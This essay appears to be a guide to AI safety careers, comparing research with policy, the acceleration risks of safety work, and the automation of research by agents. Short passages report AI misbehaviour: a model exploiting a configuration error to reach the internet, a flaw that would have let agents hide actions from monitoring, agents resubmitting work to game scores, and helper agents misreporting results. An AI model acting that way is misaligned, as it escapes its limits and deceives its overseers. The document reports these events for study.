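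The largest recent survey of AI risks doesn't show which row of the table is closer to the truth, because its "dangerous capabilities" category combines deliberate misuse, misaligned systems and accidents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 16.6% for competition between developers or states if organisations and governments added no new safeguards.

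Those percentages need careful reading. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which is a far lower bar. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards in place. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be more than 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts' estimates don't imply that figure, but it suggests that some experts gave a sizeable probability to every risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief.

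Since the inputs are this uncertain, a two- or threefold gap between subfields shouldn't decide anyone's career. Personal fit can easily matter more.

### One more person in research or in policy

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance out of their survey, and no comparable study seems to rank policy work against technical research. Head counts give little reason to prefer either, since about 600 people work in one and 500 in the other.

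The choice depends partly on whether the methods needed to prevent a catastrophe already exist. If they do and companies won't pay for them, a law could add much more than another paper. But companies can't comply with a law that requires something nobody knows how to do. The risk survey gives some support to both sides. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with no new safeguards, and only five remained above 10% with practical safeguards, so they evidently thought that wider use of such measures would help a great deal. However, the five included dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and most technical safety researchers work on those risks.

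Policy work also tends to succeed or fail all at once. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US law, the Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June 2026. It would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from passing their own laws on AI model development. Safety advocates disagreed about whether this was a good deal, and leading figures in both parties were reluctant to support the bill.

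If one more skilled person raised the chance of passing such a bill by 0.1 percentage points, their work would be worth an expected $100,000 a year in government funding, or about one salary. The case for policy work therefore depends on the audits, which would bind every frontier developer, including those with no interest in safety research. Most of that effort would be lost if the bill failed, whereas a researcher who develops a good test can publish it whatever Congress does. Auditors would need such tests too, and Critch similarly argues that research makes government demands feasible.

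Money for political campaigns has become less scarce. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a campaign group opposed to AI regulation, which started with more than $100 million, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Groups that favour AI safety had meanwhile become a major source of election funding.

Independent experts may be getting scarcer. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser who recently joined AI companies, where an entry-level research economist can earn nearly three times a typical professor's salary. They may do useful work there, and they will see things that outsiders can't, but legislators now have fewer experts to consult who have no stake in the answer. A technically trained person willing to work outside the companies could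 therefore be unusually valuable in policy.

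## Whether safety research also speeds up AI

Suppose a researcher stops an AI agent from deleting files it should leave alone. Users suffer fewer accidents, but customers who were too nervous to buy the agent now buy it, and the company spends the extra revenue on a larger model. Safety research can also shield a company from scrutiny if regulators see a respected safety team and assume the products are safe. Some people who learn machine learning to work on safety will also end up in capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more.

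80,000 Hours considers "some risk of doing harm" the most important downside of a career in technical safety. Some researchers think that other safety researchers' strategies make an existential catastrophe more likely. But 80,000 Hours says many people can best find out whether safety work suits them by taking an ordinary machine learning engineering job, which could mean improving the models they are worried about.

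### Comparing gains in safety with gains in capability

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed asking two questions about any area of safety research: how much general progress in AI would help with the problem anyway, and how much progress on the problem would make AI more capable in general. They want researchers to choose work that improves safety relative to capability.

For example, suppose that among existing models, every 10 extra points on a test of general ability have come with 5 extra points on a safety test. A new method that adds 10 points of ability and 5 of safety only continues that trend. A method that adds 5 points of safety and leaves ability unchanged makes a model safer than ordinary progress would have made it at the same level of ability.

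Hendrycks and Woodside apply the questions to each research area. They recommend work on honesty, meaning that a model says what it believes, over work on truthfulness, which also requires its beliefs to be accurate. Accuracy is a general ability that companies already pay for. Honesty research still carries some risk, because a lie detector could reveal knowledge that helps someone draw more advanced abilities from a model. Training models not to seek power does better on both questions, because general progress probably makes power-seeking worse and the training would slightly limit what a model can do. That limit also makes it hard to persuade people to use the training, especially an army.

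They accept that pure safety improvements can speed AI up a little, because people buy systems they trust, but they consider this effect small. A bigger difficulty is that researchers have to predict the effects of work they haven't done yet, and they usually have a personal stake in the answer.

### What "Safetywashing" measured

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, replaced some of that guesswork with data in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the tests on a common scale and found the single weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

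They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models, and there are no ties, the correlation is:

- correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

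Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that higher scores meant safer models. A negative correlation with capability therefore means that more capable models tended to do worse on the test.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
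| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

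The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests follow capability at least as closely as a typical ability test does. Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 40% as low, which is sensible because with only 26 models, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 39% in either direction (1.96 ÷ √25). The results for stereotypes and jailbreaks are therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

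About half the safety tests were closely tied to capability, and arguments made in advance were a poor guide to which ones. Hendrycks and Woodside, for instance, had recommended work on machine ethics. Scores on the ETHICS test rise with capability, but in a set of text adventure games that measures how ruthlessly models behave, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −49.9%). Evidently, a model can know what is right without acting on it.

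The results also show how companies can present ordinary progress as safety progress. One test of social bias has a version in which the text contains the answer, so a model mainly needs to read carefully. The test's designers included this version for comparison, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety measure.

### Why a high correlation doesn't make the work useless

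The correlations help show whether general progress would improve the score anyway, which is the first of Hendrycks and Woodside's questions. They don't show whether work on the problem makes models more capable, which is the second question and the one that matters most for the worry about doing harm. Even if bigger models give more truthful answers, a method that makes a given model more truthful won't necessarily make it more capable.

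The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, shows the difference. With lower scores being better, one simple version is:

- score = (share correct − stated confidence)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

The first part measures errors in confidence, while the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% confidence to its answers has no error in confidence, and scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A model that is right 80% of the time but always assigns 90% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Comparing these two models by their Brier scores mostly compares their accuracy. But if a researcher tries two ways of correcting the second model's confidence and its accuracy stays the same, any improvement in the score comes from the first part.

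Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score can work this way on a single model. They still want tests that rule out the misleading use by design, because researchers have ignored rules about how to use tests before. The same distinction weakens their criticism of oversight research. They show that QuALITY is mainly a test of reading ability. But when Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, they changed the procedure and kept the same judge, so any difference in results can't come from a more capable judge.

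A high correlation suggests that larger models will do better without extra help, which makes the problem less neglected than it looks. That is a good reason to choose another project, but it isn't evidence of harm. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures anything important.

The figures also describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change. GPT-6 Astra, for example, misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks but is harder to monitor. Measuring only one of those properties would give the wrong idea of how progress affects safety.

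### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. Many researchers then thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how such training might fail. He wanted to get a basic version working and then build harder methods, such as debate, on top of it. His team eventually refined RLHF for language models until it seemed ready for products, and some members moved on to deploying it.

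RLHF corrected many basic faults in models that had only learned to predict text. It gave safety researchers real failures to study, including models that learned to mislead their evaluators. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that other training methods worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face faster, more abrupt change. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, but not the top ten, and that he brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

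A critic in the comments thought this far too low, arguing that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic put its effect at the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought there was a modest difference between two models OpenAI had recently released, one trained with RLHF and an earlier one trained without it.

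The critic later cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as counter-evidence. The critic considered Sydney commercially unviable because it behaved so badly, and it had apparently been trained on example conversations instead of with RLHF. That fits the critic's view, but the claim about Sydney's training was someone else's guess.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The critic still thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

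Another objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. He answered that doing something sooner has effects of its own, and that someone has to weigh the harm against the benefits. He is right, but if companies would have adopted RLHF a year later without his work, it gets credit for only a year of the benefits, as well as blame for only a year of the harm.

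Everyone in this argument was guessing, and Christiano was judging his own work. A speed-up of days or weeks still seems more plausible than one of years, given how many other people were improving language models. Conclusions about the 2017 work don't apply to a job improving RLHF now. Companies routinely improve RLHF themselves, so one more researcher adds little to safety that they wouldn't have paid for anyway. Christiano said that further work on RLHF isn't automatically good and needs to help fix a specific failure.

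### How much speed-up would cancel the benefit

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and an extra year to prepare would reduce it to 9%. Each extra day then reduces the risk by an average of about 27 in a million (1 percentage point ÷ 365). In the earlier comparison of testing with weight security, one more person working on tests reduced the risk by 20 in a million when misalignment was the larger danger. That person would do net harm only if their work brought powerful AI forward by more than about 18 hours. If the extra year would cut the risk to 7%, the limit falls to about six hours.

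The inputs to Christiano's estimate are invented, but it gives some idea of scale. If one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI sped it up by a few days, a typical safety researcher probably speeds it up by much less than six hours. Speeding up AI is therefore a serious worry mainly for projects that could transform a product and for people who would be unusually good at capabilities research.

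### Working inside an AI company

The strongest reason to take a safety job at an AI company is access to its models. Staff can study a new model throughout its development, while Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with Astra. Staff also learn how developers train the largest models, which is hard to learn elsewhere, and they may be able to change what the company does.

Outside evaluators are starting to get access closer to what a company's own staff have. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes a deal that gives METR staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, tools and systems, but excludes some information, including the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, but METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. A company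 can therefore use outside evaluators to deflect criticism, just as it can use its own safety team.

Anthropic provided the best recent evidence that safety can affect a company's schedule. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. So people move from capabilities work to safety as well as in the other direction, although Anthropic could later move them back.

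The delay is weaker evidence of an ordinary employee's influence, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it. A six-week delay at one company also doesn't delay the whole industry by six weeks, since rivals can continue. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying that stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market listing 11 days earlier. The delay shows that a newly listed company can still slow down, but its shareholders will expect it to keep selling better models.

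OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. This safety work sped AI up in the sense that it allowed training to restart, though OpenAI might have restarted anyway without fixing the flaws. METR and Redwood separately found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

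Influence also depends on being able to speak freely. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three had raised concerns inside the company about designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

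The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's fear that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published details of the alleged violations. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a leaked design could help a competitor move faster. But the company decides what counts as sensitive, so a safety researcher may have to choose between warning outsiders and keeping their job.

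The case for joining a company is therefore strongest for work that needs its private data or systems, such as monitoring its agents or protecting its weights. It is weaker for experiments that would work as well on a model anyone can download, because the researcher would accept the commercial pressure and lend the company credibility without needing the access.

### Questions to ask about a job or project

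- If the project succeeds, will the main result be a safer model or a better product? Someone who has trouble answering could measure the method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, using the same model before and after.
- Would the next, more capable model probably solve the problem without this work? If so, a problem that gets worse with capability may be a better choice.
- Who would do the work otherwise, and how much later? The answer should reduce the estimate of the benefits as well as the harms.
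- Does the work need access that only a company can give?
- Can the team delay a launch, and has it ever done so? A manager who can describe a specific case gives better evidence than a published policy.
- Which findings can staff publish or discuss with outside evaluators, and who decides? It is worth getting the answer in writing before accepting the job.
- What would make you leave? Deciding this beforehand is easier than deciding it after several years of good pay and friendships at the company.

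## Which skills are scarce, and which AI is taking over

A worthwhile project may not need a particular applicant's skills. Most of the published evidence on which skills AI safety organisations lack comes from MATS, a fellowship programme that interviewed employers and funders in early 2024 and again in late 2025. AI agents can now do much of the work that employers most wanted in 2024, so anyone choosing what to learn also needs evidence on automation.

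### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In the 2024 interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. (One of the authors publishes under the name yams.) They described three types of researcher, who might do the following on a project to stop AI agents from sabotaging code:

- A connector opens new lines of research by linking theory to experiments. A connector might ask how to catch sabotage if models stop writing down their reasoning, then design the first experiment on a method that doesn't need it.
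- An iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing line of research. An iterator might test 30 versions of a monitor in a month, reading the cases each version missed to decide what to try next.
- An amplifier understands the research but is most useful managing people and projects. An amplifier might notice that two researchers are building the same test environment, get them to share it, and negotiate access to a company's model.

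Experienced researchers often fit more than one type. Employers' needs depended on their size:

| Type of work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

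Few employers wanted connectors, because a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea and has little use for someone with a different one. Many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

Readers raised good objections to using these answers as career advice. One pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since a connector who would start a new organisation doesn't fill a vacancy at an existing one. Another, who had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, said the team considered managers its most important hire. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten iterators, so a team can need fewer managers even though each matters more. The number of vacancies for a type of researcher is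 therefore a poor measure of how much good one more would do.

### Too few people to supervise

John Teichman conducted the later interviews for MATS Research, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described the main problem as a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations couldn't take them on, even when they had the money.

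If a senior researcher can spend 20 hours a week on supervision and each junior needs four, the researcher can supervise five juniors. A sixth would leave everyone with less help than they need. Even with a grant to pay for ten more juniors, the team would need more senior researchers to supervise them.

Organisations responded by hiring only people who needed little supervision. Because a bad hire would use up scarce time, they relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. Some large organisations had room for more staff, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

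Employers still mostly wanted iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Interviewees also expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They wanted more research taste, and more amplifiers to run projects involving several organisations. In policy work, the main shortage was of people who had worked in government and knew how it operates.

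Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, likewise told the podcast Into AI Safety that mentorship was the main bottleneck. He also said training programmes neglected amplifiers more than any other type. He sees himself as partly an amplifier, so he may overrate them, but the growing organisations interviewed in 2024 also ranked amplifiers first.

Both sets of interviews have serious limits as evidence. The reports summarise impressions and rarely say how many people held a view. MATS also chose the interviewees, trains the kinds of people it asked about, and ended both reports by inviting donations. These are reasons to discount the finding that employers value fellowships. The finding that employers can't absorb more juniors is more believable, because it is awkward for MATS, which trains them.

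The forecasts, including the expected shift towards connectors, deserve less weight than the descriptions. Interviewees' earlier predictions about future needs, made in 2024, didn't consistently agree. When a reader later asked how the 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly assessed it, but that its types still seemed useful and its predictions broadly right.

### Engineers for hire

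People who can do the technical work under someone else's direction seem easier to find than supervisors. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in IT consultancies, which hire out their staff to other companies. They identified 403 firms that offered machine learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They used keyword searches and language models to look for LinkedIn profiles of people who could, for example, build and train a language model from scratch. They estimated that there were 1,121 such people, with an 80% range of 252 to 3,165. The central estimate is nearly twice the roughly 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 head count, but it doesn't show how many would want to do safety work.

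The range is wide partly because qualified people are so rare. In a test on 585 profiles that human reviewers had rated, the combined classifier wrongly accepted 7.4% of unqualified people. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 242,000 of the 3.27 million employees. Schons and colleagues corrected for such errors by assuming how common qualified people are, from about 10% in the smallest firms to 0.1% in the largest, so their estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. When they tried the method on Anthropic, for which they had only keyword counts, they found nine qualified people among 2,000 staff.

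Their work trial is more direct evidence. In July and August 2025, eight firms had three days to extend an existing codebase with a method for removing knowledge from a model. Two reviewers scored each result mainly on whether it was correct and whether the experiments were sound. Three firms scored above 90%, two scored between 50% and 70% and received a conditional recommendation, and three scored below 50%. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same task eight times each, and every attempt scored between 30% and 40%. Most of the agents wrote usable code and clear documentation, but few ran the method to completion, and none carried out the final evaluation.

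A funder could hire capable engineers outside the usual safety organisations for $45 to $350 an hour, as shown by the eight firms that volunteered out of 97 approached. This sample is too small and self-selected to show what a typical consultancy would achieve. Even highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction, so hiring a consultancy adds engineers without reducing the need for senior people.

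### Coding

The agents in that trial are now more than a year old. By its own measurements, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds a workday to the total.

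AI's success rates on tasks generally rose between January and July, as judged by another AI system, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. One of OpenAI's teams stopped holding its sessions to help researchers with experiments after attendance fell at several such sessions.

An outside test also found that agents could do the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the answers wouldn't be online. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed since training. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments.

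The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents did the rest of the engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The two tests used different tasks, so they don't measure a year's improvement precisely, but agents mostly failed to complete experiments in 2025 and ran hundreds in 2026. The consultancies' advantage in routine engineering has probably shrunk considerably, though nobody seems to have repeated the work trial.

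The ability to judge code remains valuable. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite.

### Running experiments towards a known target

Anthropic tested its agents on work closer to an iterator's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents using Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small models that anyone can download. The failures included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

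Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result. The agent posted the score and the code where the other four could see them, and tried again.

The score for each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. Agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is:

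- overall score = (a × b × c)^(1/3)

If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the overall score is only 40%. An agent therefore couldn't get a high score by doing well on two tests and neglecting the third.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't worked on. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

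But the comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, which made the human result easy to beat.

The difference in total cost is also smaller than the difference in hourly cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher cost $150. But running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher for eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the computing used for training.

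In an early experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment covered only the ten failures, and the agents were working towards the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

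Anthropic was measuring its own system, although it released the code and tests for others to check. Even if the results are considerably overstated, agents appear to be good at improving a score that someone else has chosen. That was a large part of what employers wanted from iterators in 2024, so iterators who do little else are probably the researchers most exposed to automation.

### Choosing questions

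Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early approaches, but they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting ones. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect changed data, and when they failed, it concluded that no method of that kind would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

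AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same problems.

The evaluation covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclosed. The scores were low enough that a little reviewer bias wouldn't have changed the verdict. But newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and testing one of them might change it.

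OpenAI's figures also support this. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still set research priorities. However, deciding what to do takes fewer words than writing the code to do it, so that share understates how much planning the agents do.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas supplied by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which should worry people who are relying on research taste. Taste in choosing a method may be worth little when the goal is fixed and each attempt takes half an hour. But people had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them, and the experiment didn't test whether agents could have made those choices.

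Judging from a few studies, taste in choosing problems looks safer from automation than taste in choosing methods. This may not hold for long, as OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Checking results

An agent that produces hundreds of results is useful only if someone can tell which are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system sabotaged it. Much of the work has no clear right answer and is hard to supervise, so it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly conclude that their next model was safe.

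Current systems give some support to this concern. The gains from Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong agents reportedly disappeared in production. In the newer experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise as cheating.

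Agents can do some checking. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in their runs where helper agents invented or misreported results, and the lead agent caught all five. The AI reviewers also repeatedly and correctly rejected drafts. But both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

The scarce skill is finding errors that make a result look better than it is, especially when the usual tests miss them. This takes statistics, a good understanding of the method, and the patience to read raw records. The skill will probably become more valuable as AI agents produce more results to check, unless AI also becomes reliable at checking them.

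### Managing people

None of these studies tested whether AI could manage a research team. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test assigned work to other agents, but managing people also involves settling disagreements, hiring, and noticing when someone is stuck and reluctant to admit it. Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision often weren't good at compromise. These organisations were willing to hire managers with less vision because their existing leaders could supply it.

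Amplifiers therefore seem less exposed to automation than iterators, but this is largely a guess. If organisations need fewer juniors, they will also need fewer people to manage them. They may still need managers for work with other organisations, such as arranging for outside evaluators to examine a company's models.

### How automation changes the value of a junior researcher

Suppose a project takes ten weeks: six for coding and running experiments, two for checking results and two for choosing what to do. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks. Checking and choosing then take up 87% of the time, compared with 40% before. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the project would still take four weeks. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

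Senior researchers can have agents write the code for their experiments, so juniors who mainly do that work become less valuable. But agents also let one person run experiments that used to take a small team, which makes it more valuable for a junior to be able to check results and make sensible choices.

AI could also increase or decrease the supervision each junior needs. The senior researcher with 20 hours a week could supervise five juniors who each needed four hours. If agents triple each junior's output and the senior researcher has to check all of it, each junior needs 12 hours, and the senior researcher can properly supervise only one. If juniors check their own results and ask for help only with difficult decisions, each might need two hours, and the senior researcher could supervise ten. These numbers are invented to show why employers might want fewer juniors overall and still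 compete for the most independent ones.

In the longer term, juniors may lose the work that used to teach them judgement. According to yams and colleagues, iterators developed taste by running many experiments and discussing them with other researchers. If organisations give all the routine experiments to agents and stop hiring beginners, the shortage of supervisors will get worse as the current ones leave.

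Agents could also speed up that learning, since a junior researcher can now see the results of far more experiments in a year. This will probably help only those who predict each result beforehand and work out why when they are wrong. Those who just read the agent's summaries may not improve their judgement much.

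## Ways into the work and what each costs

Employers want people who need little supervision, and learning to work that way takes time, money or both. There are five common routes, and many people combine them.

| Route | Entry bar | Length | Pay | Likely next job | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in machine learning | Roughly two papers and strong academic references | 4–6 years | Student stipend | Research lead or professor | A poor supervisor, or a topic that AI overtakes |
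| Research engineering | Strong software engineering, often some machine learning | Weeks to a couple of years of preparation | $160,000–257,000 in one recent US advertisement | Senior engineer, sometimes research lead | The job turns into routine coding or product work |
| Fellowship | About 6% of applicants get into MATS | 10 weeks to 4 months, plus any extension | About $19,000–65,000 in total | Job at a safety organisation or the host company | It ends without a job or a strong reference |
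| Move from another technical field | Expertise that safety teams lack | A few months to a year | Current salary until the move | Specialist on a safety team | Starting again as a junior programmer |
| Independent work | None | As long as the money lasts | Savings or a grant | Fellowship or job | Nobody corrects the work or vouches for it |

### Working while learning

80,000 Hours thinks strong software engineers can apply for some research engineering jobs straight away, without a background in machine learning. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, reported Anthropic's view that machine learning was easier to teach than what engineers learn from years of writing code. That experience now matters mainly for judging code that AI agents write.

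Pay is the clearest advantage of this route. The range in the table comes from Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Machine Learning Engineer*, a listing for a job at the AI security company Gray Swan. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with 80,000 Hours' older figure of a $222,000 median for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020. Someone who turned down a job at the bottom of Gray Swan's range for a five-year PhD with an assumed $40,000 stipend would earn $600,000 less before tax over those five years.

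People from other technical fields can often keep their current job while they learn. MATS welcomes technical researchers who have never done machine learning, if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. ARENA's engineering course in May and June 2026 included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. A good physicist who switches risks becoming an average programmer, competing with younger programmers and with AI agents. Switching makes most sense when the new job uses what the person already knows.

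Independent work is the easiest route to start and probably the hardest to finish. MATS lists several funders that may pay for independent research or training, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. But 80,000 Hours warns that many people who study alone struggle without structure or a mentor. Someone who lives on $3,000 a month of savings for six months spends $18,000, and may still have no reference from a researcher whom employers trust. Independent work is better as a short step toward something else, with an end date set in advance.

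### Getting into a fellowship

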